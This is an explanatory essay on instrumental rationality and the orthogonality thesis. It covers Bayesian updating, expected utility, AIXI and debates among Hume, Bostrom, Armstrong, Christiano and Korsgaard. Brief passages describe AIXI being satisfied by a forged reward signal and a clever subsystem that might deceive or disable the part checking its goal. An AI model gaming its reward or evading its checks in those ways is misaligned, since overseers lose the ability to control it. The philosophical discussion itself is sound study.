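# Instrumental rationality as prediction plus choice, and whether it is independent of values

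## What the definition says

Instrumental rationality is skill in choosing means to one's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives a broad definition, on which a person is instrumentally rational to the extent that the means she takes suit her ends. Nearly everyone who writes about practical reasoning accepts this as part of being rational, but they have long disagreed about what else rationality requires. A person may be excellent at working out how to get what she wants, and want something pointless or terrible. Some philosophers think that makes her irrational. Others, who usually trace their view to David Hume, think she may be wicked or foolish but has made no mistake of reasoning. Writers on artificial intelligence have joined the dispute more recently, because they want to know whether a very capable machine would have decent goals simply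 by being capable.

How the dispute looks depends on how one defines instrumental rationality. On one common definition, an agent (a person, or anything else that can deliberate and act) is instrumentally rational if it evaluates evidence well and then picks the action it predicts will best serve its final ends, the things it wants for their own sake. An instrumental end is something it wants only as a means. A father who wants money to pay for his daughter's operation wants the money instrumentally, but he probably wants her health for its own sake. If the hospital charges nothing, then wanting money for the operation was a mistake that better information would have corrected. The definition provides no such test for whether he is mistaken to want his daughter to be healthy.

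### From evidence to credences

Bayesian epistemology is the usual way to make "evaluates evidence well" exact. It expresses degrees of belief as probabilities, called credences, so someone who is 80 percent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* puts two norms at the core of the theory. First, an agent's credences in a set of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities should be non-negative and add up to 1. Second, when the agent learns something, it should set its credence to zero in every possibility the evidence rules out, then scale up the others by a common factor until they add up to 1 again. This preserves their ratios, so if the agent thought one of the surviving possibilities twice as likely as another, it still does.

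For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, this procedure gives the same answer as Bayes' rule, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* in this form, give or take the notation:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the credence in the hypothesis before the evidence came in. P(E given H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

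Suppose a dam has a 0.2 chance of failing this winter if nobody intervenes, and a gauge that checks for cracks gives a positive reading. The gauge reads positive for 90 percent of dams that will fail and 30 percent of dams that won't. Out of 1,000 such dams, 200 will fail, and 180 of those will give a positive reading, as will 240 of the 800 that will stand. The positive reading rules out the other 580 dams, leaving 420, of which 180 will fail. The credence in failure should now be 180/420, which is 3/7 or about 0.43. The formula gives the same result, 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ 0.42.

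The 90 percent is the chance of getting this reading if the dam is going to fail. The chance that the dam will fail, given the reading, is under 50 percent, because sound dams are so much more common that their false alarms outnumber the true ones.

Bayes' rule does not supply the starting probability of 0.2, a gap philosophers call the problem of the priors. If a field researcher has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black, the two core norms do not settle whether she should become more confident that the next one will be black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this is because her confidence rises on some coherent priors and stays the same or falls on others. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians require more, typically that an agent spread its credence evenly over certain possibilities unless it has a reason not to. "Evaluates evidence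 well" is therefore less precise than the formula makes it look, and two people can both update faultlessly and still disagree about the dam because they started with different priors. In what follows, everyone starts from 0.2.

### From credences to a choice

The other half of the definition is about picking an action, and here the standard account is expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets up the problem with acts, which the agent can perform; states, which are outside its control; and outcomes, which result from an act in a state. The agent prefers some outcomes to others for themselves, and prefers acts for the outcomes they may lead to, so the line between final and instrumental ends runs between outcomes and acts. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility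 of an act is then the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the act makes each outcome:

EU(A) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o given A) × U(o)

The agent should choose the act with the highest total, or any one of them if there is a tie.

An engineer and a saboteur have both seen the gauge. The engineer values a standing dam at 100 and a failed one at 0, while the saboteur values a failed dam at 100 and a standing one at 0. Each can leave the dam alone, reinforce it so that it never fails, or weaken it so that it always does. Reinforcing or weakening the dam subtracts 10 from the value of the outcome for whoever does it. The state, which neither of them controls, is whether the dam would fail if left alone, and both give that a probability of 3/7.

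| Act | Chance that the dam stands | Expected utility for the engineer | Expected utility for the saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 4/7 | 57.1 | 42.9 |
| Reinforce it | 1 | 90 | −10 |
| Weaken it | 0 | −10 | 90 |

The engineer chooses to reinforce and the saboteur to weaken only because their utility functions differ. They have the same evidence, update on it by the same rule, arrive at the same credence and apply the same rule of choice.

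On this definition the saboteur is as rational as the engineer. If he had made the mistake about the 90 percent, he would have put the chance of failure at 0.9. Leaving the dam alone would then have looked as good to him as weakening it (90 either way), and he might well have stayed at home, even though that option was worth only 42.9 to him on the evidence. That would have been a failure of instrumental rationality. His desire to flood the valley is not such a failure, though it may be faulty in other ways.

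### What goes into the utility function

The numbers in a utility function have to represent the relative strength of preferences as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 0.6. If she assigns 10 to being dry and unencumbered, 5 to being dry but carrying an umbrella, and 0 to being wet, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so she should take it. If the figures are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella is worth 4.4 and taking it only 4. The answer changes because being wet is now less bad compared with the nuisance of carrying the umbrella.

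One can measure those distances with gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. One then varies the odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The scale's starting point and units are arbitrary. The engineer's decision about the dam would be the same if her 100 were 1,000, as long as the cost of the work also went up tenfold. The work would still cost her a tenth of the difference in value between a standing dam and a failed one, so she should reinforce the dam whenever she puts the chance of failure above a tenth.

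The definition doesn't require agents to be selfish. A parent who would die to save a child has a utility function, and so does someone who would rather give to charity than go out to dinner. In decision theory, "value" just means value according to the agent. The lottery about Cardiff measures what the traveller wants without giving her a reason to want it. The utility function comes from outside in the sense that neither Bayes' rule nor the formula for expected utility generates one, and both work on whatever inputs they are given.

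Decision theorists often don't judge whether an agent's desires are appropriate or whether his beliefs are reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their subject a "minimal account of rationality" for this reason. The definition here does set a standard for beliefs, though it allows any coherent ends, even silly ones. An agent with coherent but silly beliefs about the dam fails to meet it because he has evaluated the evidence badly.

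There is some dispute about how to read "given A" in the rule of choice. This doesn't affect the dam example, because neither person's decision is evidence about the condition the dam was already in. It does matter in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor who is usually right has put a million dollars in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing in it if she predicted that you would also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box, because they count your choice as evidence about what is in it. Causal decision theorists take both, because your choice can't change what is already there. In *Doing your best (while making do with less)*, Ryan Doody (2016) argues that the causal answer follows from the nature of instrumental rationality, which he takes to be ranking one's options by one's best estimates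 of how their actual values compare.

Some philosophers also doubt the whole formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a survey of rivals to expected utility, calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists four serious challenges to it: infinite or unbounded values, goods that may not be comparable, probabilities too vague for a single number, and aversion to risk. So people who agree on all the predictions and the ends can still disagree about which action is best.

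### Bostrom's wording and Yudkowsky's

Two writers on artificial intelligence did much to make the definition widely used. One is the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), who in *The Superintelligent Will* uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Planning is a useful addition because the formula for expected utility only ranks acts that someone has already thought of, such as reinforcing the dam.

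Bostrom prefers the word "intelligence" to "rationality" because some philosophers use "rationality" in a more demanding sense, in which certain preferences are irrational because of their content. He takes no position on whether they are right. He wants to know what different kinds of system would do, and a system that is irrational by that standard might still be very powerful.

In *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the online forum LessWrong, instead separates epistemic rationality ("systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs") from instrumental rationality ("systematically achieving your values"). Probability theory is the standard for the first and decision theory for the second. He concedes that nobody can do the full calculations for most real problems, which is a good reason to think of both as skills that come in degrees.

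On Yudkowsky's division, the saboteur who misread the gauge made an epistemic error, which then harmed him in practice. The definition used here counts epistemic rationality as part of instrumental rationality, so the misreading is already a failure of instrumental rationality. The difference matters for the argument about values, because if evaluating evidence well requires caring about some things rather than others, then so does instrumental rationality.

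### Other things the term can mean

Many philosophers use "instrumental rationality" to mean a kind of coherence among a person's attitudes. Someone is incoherent in this way if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, and does not intend the means. Philosophers dispute whether she ought then to intend the means or only to avoid that combination of attitudes. Coherence is much easier to achieve than competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man whose strongest desire is for health but who intends, out of habit, to smoke. He believes that he has to light up to smoke, so he lights up. Lighting up fits his intention to smoke, but smoking is a bad choice given his desire for health.

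Another of its characters wants a gin and tonic and pours from a bottle that she believes contains gin, but it contains petrol. She too is coherent. Whether she is instrumentally rational under this definition depends on her evidence, which the coherence test leaves out. If the bottle had a gin label and an intact seal, she reasoned well and was unlucky, but if it smelled of petrol, she reasoned badly.

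Other people use the term for success. Yudkowsky sometimes calls instrumental rationality "winning", and it is easy to slide from there to the thought that whoever wins was rational. Consider a gambler who puts her savings on a single number at roulette and sees it come up. The wheel has 37 pockets and the casino pays 35 to 1, so on average she loses about 2.7 percent of whatever she stakes. If what she wants is money, and losing her savings would hurt her at least as much, pound for pound, as winning would help, then the bet was a bad choice, and it remains one after she has collected. (If she needed 36 times her savings by midnight to pay off someone violent, and had no other way of getting it, it may have been a good one. Her ends come into it even here.)

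The engineer could reason correctly and still lose what she cares about. If the gauge had come back negative, the chance of failure would have been 20 in 580, or about 3.4 percent. Leaving the dam alone would have been worth 96.6 to her, against 90 for reinforcing it, so leaving it alone would have been the rational choice even if the dam then collapsed.

The word "systematically" in Yudkowsky's definition is meant to exclude cases like the gambler's, since she won't keep winning. But even systematic success isn't quite the same as competence. If someone had tampered with every gauge in the country, even the most careful engineer's dams would keep failing year after year, until she had some evidence of the tampering. The definition concerns what an agent does with the evidence it has.

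Finally, "instrumental rationality" sometimes refers to a thesis about practical reason, which *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) describes as the general human capacity for deciding by reflection what to do. The thesis is that practical rationality consists only of taking the means to one's ends. On the most common version, a person ought to do whatever would best satisfy her strongest present desires for things she wants for their own sake.

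The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that intending to press a certain button is necessary and sufficient for starting one. If what people ought to do depends only on their desires, he ought to intend to press it, but if it depends on what is really of value, he presumably ought not to. Supporters of both views can agree that pressing the button is the effective means to his end. The first view also implies that people are not irrational to refuse to act morally when doing so would not serve their ends.

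The definition does not include the orthogonality thesis. Someone who accepts the definition can call the saboteur instrumentally rational and still either assert or deny that he is irrational in some further way for wanting what he wants. The definition separates skill from ends, but they may not be so easy to separate in an actual agent. Evidence limits what a competent agent can believe about the dam: nobody who started from 0.2 and read the gauge properly ends up at 0.9. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that hardly anything limits what such an agent can want. His opponents think that an agent who reasoned well enough would come to see that some ends are not worth having, or that it could not have learned to read the gauge without already valuing something.

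## The view that competence and values are independent

The saboteur at the dam reads his gauge correctly and chooses the act that best serves his wish to flood the valley. People who accept the independence claim think he could become far better at prediction and planning than any human and still want the flood, because those skills place little or no limit on what an agent wants for its own sake.

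### Hume on reason and passion

The classic source for this view is *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume argued against the old idea that a good person governs the passions by reason. By "passions" he meant desires and emotions generally, including calm ones. He set out to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion in directing the will.

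Some reasoning is abstract, as in mathematics, and some concerns causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will settle the debt. If he had no use for the total, the arithmetic would not move him to do anything. Reasoning about causes is similar. When we expect pain or pleasure from something, we want to avoid it or get it, and we come to feel the same way about whatever we discover to be its causes. If we cared about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that they were connected would not move us either.

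Hume concludes that reason cannot hold a passion back either, because only a contrary impulse can do that, and reason produces no impulse of its own. He adds that a passion cannot be false. A belief is false when it misrepresents something, but a passion represents nothing, just as being thirsty or over five feet tall represents nothing. This is hard to accept as stated, since people are usually angry about something. But the independence claim requires only the weaker point that a desire is not a prediction, so making someone's predictions more accurate need not change what they ultimately want.

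Hume allows that we may loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief or leads us to choose means that won't work. If he longs for a piece of fruit because he thinks it delicious, and you convince him that it isn't, the longing stops. But he thinks a passion that involves no such mistake cannot be contrary to reason. It would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", to choose his own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer what he admits is his lesser good to his greater.

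Hume also tries to explain why reason seems to fight the passions. On this account, some desires, such as benevolence and the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. Someone who turns down a drink for the sake of his health does so because his desire for health is stronger than his desire for the drink.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

While Hume was writing about what moves people, Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and claims that almost every point on it represents a possible agent. On this view, a brilliant agent could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or only to make as many paperclips as it could. The second agent, the paperclip maximiser, has become the stock example.

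The thesis implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, but someone could accept it and still expect nearly all the intelligent machines that people build to be kind. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis as the premise that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning does not ensure that it will care about human welfare or the moral good. Bostrom points out that the thesis doesn't make it easy in practice to give a machine whatever goal one likes.

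Bostrom admits some exceptions to this independence. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complex ends. An agent may also need some processing power to connect its ends to its decisions, and without that connection it would hardly count as having ends. A mind that could alter itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses the word "intelligence" rather than "rationality" to avoid the dispute over whether preferences themselves can be irrational. Derek Parfit thought it irrational to be indifferent to one's own suffering on future Tuesdays. Bostrom can agree, as long as someone with that indifference could still be an excellent planner.

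Hume's theory of motivation, on which beliefs never motivate without a desire, would remove one objection to the thesis. The objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire certain beliefs, perhaps about what is good, that would motivate it by themselves. Philosophers dispute Hume's theory, but Bostrom thinks the thesis could survive without it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them. An agent might also become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs, because it lacked some faculty needed to grasp moral facts. Or it might be possible to build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to belief or desire, but which still steers the world very effectively towards a given result.

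The appeal to overriding desires is the easiest of these to believe, since people often do what they sincerely think is wrong. The alien system is only a supposition. Bostrom's opponents are most likely to dispute the missing faculty. If people discover moral facts by the same sort of reasoning that they use to discover other facts, one would expect an agent that was superb at discovering other facts to discover moral ones too, but Bostrom says only that it might not.

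### The argument from questions of fact

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, makes a more direct argument that does not rely on human motivation. It begins with the questions of how many paperclips a given policy would produce and how to find a policy that would produce many. These are questions of fact, and an expert on factories could answer them without having a view on whether paperclips are worth making. If a system can answer them, a system could also carry out the policy those answers identify. It would never have to judge that paperclips are good, so its success would not depend on a mistaken judgment that more intelligence would correct.

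Some people defend the thesis merely by pointing to the huge number of possible minds, some of which must surely want paperclips. This argument may prove too much, since the same reasoning implies that some minds believe 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital concedes the parallel, and also that minds with that belief might well be weak or defective. The argument from questions of fact avoids this problem, because an agent that is wrong about 2 + 2 will sooner or later make a practical error, such as ordering the wrong amount of wire, whereas wanting only paperclips does not in itself make any of an agent's predictions wrong.

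One might object that a paperclip maximizer would be a poor scientist, because without curiosity it would have no reason to study electromagnetism. Arbital answers that if you can see that studying electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips later, so can any agent that predicts as well as you do, and it will study electromagnetism for that reason. This seems right about an agent that already predicts well. But choosing which experiments to run requires some way of ranking them, as Arbital acknowledges, and the answer relies on much the same knowledge being useful for a wide range of final ends. It also doesn't settle whether an agent could become a good predictor in the first place without caring about evidence for its own sake.

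Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any tractable goal (one that intelligent effort could make progress on), there is a possible agent that pursues it. Making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, for example, is not a tractable goal. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and that pursuing the goal for its own sake is no harder than working out how to achieve it.

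In one test of the strong form, aliens credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People could manage the intellectual work this would require, building factories and doing research while still looking after themselves. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can do at least as well as people who want the money. Only the reason for doing the task differs, so if the strong form is false, the agent must have some handicap that the paid people lack. For instance, it might have to avoid noticing how pointless paperclips are, and this blind spot might impair its thinking about other things. It might also find it unusually hard to make sure that it kept wanting paperclips, which Arbital also counts as a handicap.

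The thought experiment by itself doesn't rule out such a handicap. The people who take the money are already competent and have a full set of human values. Their success shows that a mind with other goals can pursue paperclips well. Showing that the other goals are unnecessary would require an agent without them.

### An ideal agent whose ends are a free choice

We can specify such an agent by giving it finite lists of policies and outcomes, a model that gives the probability of each outcome under each policy, and a utility function U. Like the engineer and the saboteur, it chooses a policy with the highest expected utility. If U is the number of paperclips in the outcome, the agent maximises the expected number of paperclips. If we replace U with −U, it minimises that number using the same predictions. This rule works for any U that assigns a finite number to each outcome, because at least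 one policy on a finite list must have the highest expected utility.

The agent is not very impressive, because somebody had to supply the model. A more ambitious construction is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. As Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes it, AIXI combines a universal method of learning from experience with the standard theory of making decisions in sequence. The agent acts, receives a percept, and acts again, in an environment that it knows nothing about at the start. It considers, roughly speaking, every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives the simpler ones more weight at first and adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule as the percepts come in. If w(ν) is the initial weight of a hypothesis ν, h is a history of actions and percepts, and π is a policy,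 then its overall prediction is

ξ(h given π) = the sum, over all hypotheses ν, of w(ν) × ν(h given π)

and it chooses the policy with the highest value of

V(π) = the sum, over all histories h, of ξ(h given π) × u(h)

Histories can go on forever, in which case the second sum is an integral. In the original model, each percept includes a number called the reward, and u(h) is the total reward in the history, with later rewards usually counting for less. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, generalise the model so that u need not be total reward. They prove that a best policy exists for any continuous u. Roughly, u is continuous if whatever happens far enough in the future makes very little difference to its value.

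One of their examples shows how the choice of u matters. At each step the agent can take a safe action, which earns a reward of 1, or a risky one, which earns 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. A reward at the first step counts for half its value, at the second step for a quarter, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. Always taking the risk is worth only 2/3, because the agent is less and less likely to survive to receive each reward. So an agent that wants reward plays safe. An agent with the same beliefs about the environment that cares only about receiving a 2 at the first step takes the risk, because for it playing safe is worth 0 and taking the risk is worth 1/2.

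The original AIXI has a fixed goal, which is to maximise reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's earlier introduction to the model, emphasises that it has no adjustable parameters, and this includes its goal. If AIXI is rewarded for each paperclip it makes, it will make paperclips, but a forged reward signal would serve its goal just as well. This limit is easy to overlook. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong wrote in an online draft of *General purpose intelligence* that AIXI would work with any utility function. A commenter objected that it could maximise only a reward that it sensed, and the published paper refers to reward signals instead.

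Wyeth and Hutter's version can want many more things, but all of them are features of its own history of actions and percepts. It can want the experience of seeing many paperclips, which isn't the same as wanting many paperclips to exist. The simple agent with the finite list can want paperclips themselves, but only because somebody gave it a model of the world that already included them. These formulas therefore don't give us a single agent that can both learn about the world from nothing and have any goal at all about it. The thesis as stated on Arbital allows that particular designs may restrict an agent's goals, since it requires only that some suitable design exist for each goal.

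Still, the constructions prove that ideal prediction and choice can serve very strange ends without contradiction. Anyone who thinks that every possible intelligent agent must value, say, the welfare of all sentient creatures must either deny that the constructions are intelligent agents or give up the claim.

The formulas above prove much less about real agents, which all have limited computing power. No computer could run AIXI, because it considers more hypotheses than any machine could check. A real agent has to take shortcuts, and the formulas don't guarantee that equally good shortcuts exist for every end. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also objects that classical decision theory simply assumes that knowledge and values are separate. That is true of these formulas, where u is independent of ξ because Wyeth and Hutter wrote it as a separate term. One consistent model is still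 enough to refute the claim that such a separation is impossible, whatever the model assumes. But it doesn't show whether knowledge and values will also be separate in minds that evolve or learn.

### Armstrong on agents that could exist

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), tries to extend the thesis from ideal agents to real ones. He first narrows it, because he says it is false if taken literally. An agent might want to prove a theorem that is always just out of reach of a more intelligent version of itself, so becoming more intelligent would not help. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

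Suppose that an agent like AIXI, with its impossible resources, has some goal G and tries to design an agent that could run in our world and would achieve G as well as possible. Armstrong argues that the result would be a highly intelligent real-world agent with goal G. The argument works even though the designer could never exist, because it only requires that the design could. Someone who denies the thesis therefore has to say that, for some G, this designer would fail, a human society would fail even with a million years and every incentive to succeed, and every possible course of training or evolution would fail too. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

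The claims that opponents of the thesis must accept are probably less of a burden than they look. Armstrong says they mostly follow from a single claim, that no efficient real-world algorithm has goal G, so anyone with a good reason to believe that claim can accept the others too. The thought experiment doesn't refute it, because the designer would certainly find the best possible agent for pursuing G, but that agent might be mediocre. Opponents do still have to name a goal and explain why no efficient algorithm could have it. For agents that people could build, Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely, not to have proved it.

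For machines of roughly human ability, Armstrong starts from the range of human motives, from religious saints to serial killers, and looks for ways to extend it. Someone with a gun to his head will work hard and cleverly at almost anything. A machine could combine the roles of gunman and victim, with a simple part that checks whether a goal G is going well and punishes the clever part if it isn't. The whole machine would then behave as if it wanted G. This would last only as long as the clever part couldn't deceive or disable the simple part, though Armstrong suggests that the clever part might come to adopt G as its own, as hostages sometimes side with their captors.

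He has a better argument about oracles, by which he means superintelligent systems that accurately answer questions about the world. If an agent of ordinary human ability wants G and has an oracle, it can ask what would follow from each of its options and take the one that is best for G. Together they make a superintelligent agent with goal G, so anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible has to think such an oracle is impossible too. This is a concrete version of the argument from questions of fact. It is hard to resist, because any superintelligent agent must be able to predict what its actions would lead to, and one would have to explain why an agent with different ends could not use that ability. The pair might be slow, however, because the human-level agent still has to think of the options and ask about them.

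A commenter on the draft of *General purpose intelligence* suggested a way the thesis might fail. Agents might be unable to improve themselves beyond a certain point without philosophical ability, a knack for solving confusing problems that nobody knows how to state precisely. The same ability might reliably lead an agent to decide that one particular goal is the right one. Then every agent beyond that point would have that goal. Armstrong replied that he wanted to show only that this was very unlikely. The commenter thought even "very unlikely" was too strong. Neither could say much about how philosophical ability works, so it is hard to see how either could have persuaded the other.

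### Christiano's doubt about efficiency

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned whether an argument about ideal agents applies to real ones. Yudkowsky had given the thesis a probability of 99 percent. In a comment on the Arbital article, Christiano (2015) asked whether "arbitrarily powerful" agents included a stupid search with unlimited computing power. If the agents also had to be efficient, he thought 99 percent was "clearly crazy". In his view, the only robust argument for the thesis was that unbounded agents could probably have any goal, and that argument had no bearing on efficiency.

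Yudkowsky asked whether it would be enough for the thesis if a paperclip maximiser thought 95 percent as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources and had about equal technology. Christiano had been assuming a stricter standard, under which the gap must shrink towards zero as the agents become more sophisticated. If 50 percent efficiency were enough, he would call the thesis "very likely", but he would still consider 99 percent confidence far too high.

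He gave some examples of what might go wrong. A powerful agent might contain many internal processes, some of which tend to multiply for their own sake. An agent with a definite goal would have to keep working to suppress them, whereas one that only wanted to spread its influence could let its character drift. Another possibility is that the most useful learning algorithms work by optimising something the system senses, so that directing them at anything else would use a constant share of its resources. An agent's goal might also have to shape its behaviour in fairly fine detail, which would give agents with complex goals slightly more work than agents with simple ones.

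None of this supports the hope that very intelligent agents will be good. Human values are complicated and mostly concern things outside the agent, so they are more likely than the goal of making paperclips to carry a penalty. Christiano made the same point and thought that most of the plausible ways for the thesis to fail would be bad news.

A small penalty might not matter much. In his rough model, two projects race, and each one's productivity varies randomly by about a factor of two. A project with a 5 percent penalty still wins about 48 percent of the time. The penalty matters more if there are many competitors, or if the race is long enough for luck to even out.

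Christiano's doubt barely affects the weak form of the thesis, but it is a serious problem for anyone who is nearly certain of the strong form. He didn't claim to know of a goal that agents can't pursue efficiently. He called his examples vaguely understood possibilities, and gave more weight to the general point that nobody really understands this subject.

### Whether the view wins by definition

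If "intelligence" means skill at serving whatever ends one has, it is compatible with any ends by definition. A critic may object that real intelligence includes asking whether one's goals are any good. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) considers a version of this objection, according to which a truly intelligent agent would take the long view, consider everyone affected and avoid irreversible losses. The paper replies that these are marks of wisdom, which is a different property from intelligence. This does little to settle the disagreement, since the critic and the paper are each recommending a way to use the word "intelligence".

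It is better to accept the critic's use of the word "intelligent". If the saboteur can read the gauge and breach the dam, the people in the valley are in danger whether or not he is truly intelligent. Arbital makes the same point about a mind that could build Dyson spheres, vast structures that would capture a star's energy. Such a mind would be just as powerful if we refused to call it intelligent.

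Intelligence in the thin sense is still a demanding standard. Hutter favours defining it as the ability to perform well in a wide range of environments. He reports that a practical approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. This definition doesn't guarantee that the ability can be combined with any goal. A critic could accept it and still argue, as a claim about minds, that agents get good at prediction only by coming to care about certain things.

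Defenders of the thesis are at more risk of making it true by definition when they decide what counts as a goal. Geraschenko (2016), another commenter on the Arbital article, suspected that the thesis was either true and useless or useful and implausible. Defenders had told him that circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, don't count as a goal. But if they exclude every goal that is incompatible with intelligence, the thesis means only that intelligent agents can have whatever goals intelligent agents can have.

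Yudkowsky replied that nothing he wanted to infer from the thesis depended on circular preferences. A paperclip maximiser and a friendly agent are both still possible without them. A separate reason to exclude them is that an agent with circular preferences over three options has no best choice among them. These points apply only to circular preferences. Geraschenko thought there were probably theorems to be found that would rule out other goals for sufficiently powerful agents, though he did not offer one.

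## The view that reason also judges ends

Critics of the independence claim can agree that the saboteur reads his gauge well and picks an effective way to flood the valley. But they think reasoning well about what to do also requires asking whether the flood is worth causing. In their view, if he had thought about that properly, he would have seen that it wasn't.

Many of these critics follow Immanuel Kant, who distinguished two kinds of command. A hypothetical imperative depends on your ends, such as "sit the entrance test if you intend to go to law school." A categorical imperative, such as the command to help someone drowning nearby, applies to you whatever your ends are. Followers of Hume usually accept hypothetical imperatives but reject categorical ones. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks this position is unstable.

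### Korsgaard on taking the means

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (2008) points out that most philosophers find it uncontroversial that we must take the means to our ends. They argue only about whether practical reason requires anything more, such as morality or prudence. She asks why we must take the means at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good test case from John Broome. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through an open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. His reasoning has clearly gone wrong, yet he has no false beliefs. Hume traced every fault of this kind to a false belief, so he would have nothing to criticise. Some philosophers conclude that Hume did not really think reason requires us to take the means to our ends, and that he was a sceptic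 about practical reason altogether.

A follower of Hume might say that the guest failed to act on what he most wanted. But if what he most wanted was whatever desire actually moved him, then he most wanted to go on singing, and he found an effective way to do it. On that reading nobody could fail to pursue what they most want, so telling people to pursue it would give them no guidance, which is roughly Korsgaard's complaint against the empiricist tradition. She also rejects the older rationalist answer, that we ought to take the means to our ends simply as a truth of reason, because it doesn't explain how that truth could move anyone.

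Korsgaard's own answer depends on the difference between wanting something and deciding to pursue it. I can coherently want an expensive car without intending to do the sort of job that would pay for it. But if I decide to buy the car, I commit myself to doing what it takes. She thinks that to make such a commitment, I must see the end as good in some way and think there is a reason to pursue it. If I then do nothing about it, I have broken a rule that I gave myself. She concludes that nothing could require us to take the means to our ends unless there were also some ends we had to have.

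A simpler argument reaches a similar conclusion. Reasons seem to pass from ends to means, so if there is a reason to save a drowning child, there is a reason to throw her a rope. But if this were the only truth about reasons for action, there would be no reason to save the child or to do anything else, and so no reason to throw the rope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Robert Nozick and Jean Hampton, alongside Korsgaard, among those who have argued along these lines.

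Many people reject categorical imperatives because they can't see how they could fit into the world that science describes. Hampton also argued that the "ought" in "you ought to take the means to your ends" is just as hard to fit in. Stephen Finlay explains in *Against All Reason?* how this becomes an objection to Hume's followers. They say that every "ought" depends on desires, but they also seem to rely on the rule that people ought to take the means to their ends, which is supposed to bind everyone, whatever they desire. If they accept one such rule, the objection goes, they have no principled reason to reject others.

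### Ways out for the follower of Hume

The argument about the rope shows only that there must be some truth about reasons besides the one about means. That truth could be that people have reason to get whatever they most strongly desire. If so, the saboteur has a reason to flood the valley, and therefore a reason to use the explosives. The argument doesn't rule out this view, though anyone who holds it has to explain why a desire should provide a reason just because it is strong.

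Another way out is to treat the requirement as one of coherence. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he can do so only if he intends to kill his rival. It would be strange if reason told him to intend the murder. Many philosophers therefore say that he must either intend the killing, give up the end, for instance by resigning, or stop believing that the killing is necessary. The singing guest breaks this rule whether or not his life is worth saving, so the rule doesn't seem to depend on reason requiring any particular ends. It doesn't explain why anyone ought to be coherent, and philosophers have given several answers but haven't agreed on one.

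Korsgaard's account of commitment also has difficulties. R. Jay Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, agrees with her that choosing is more than being moved by a desire. But he objects that people sometimes choose to do things in which they see nothing good, and they can still choose the means well or badly. Korsgaard also argues that if timidity, idleness or depression always diverted someone from her ends, she would have no will of her own, only a succession of impulses. That may be true, but a single lapse wouldn't have this effect, so the argument doesn't explain what is wrong with one.

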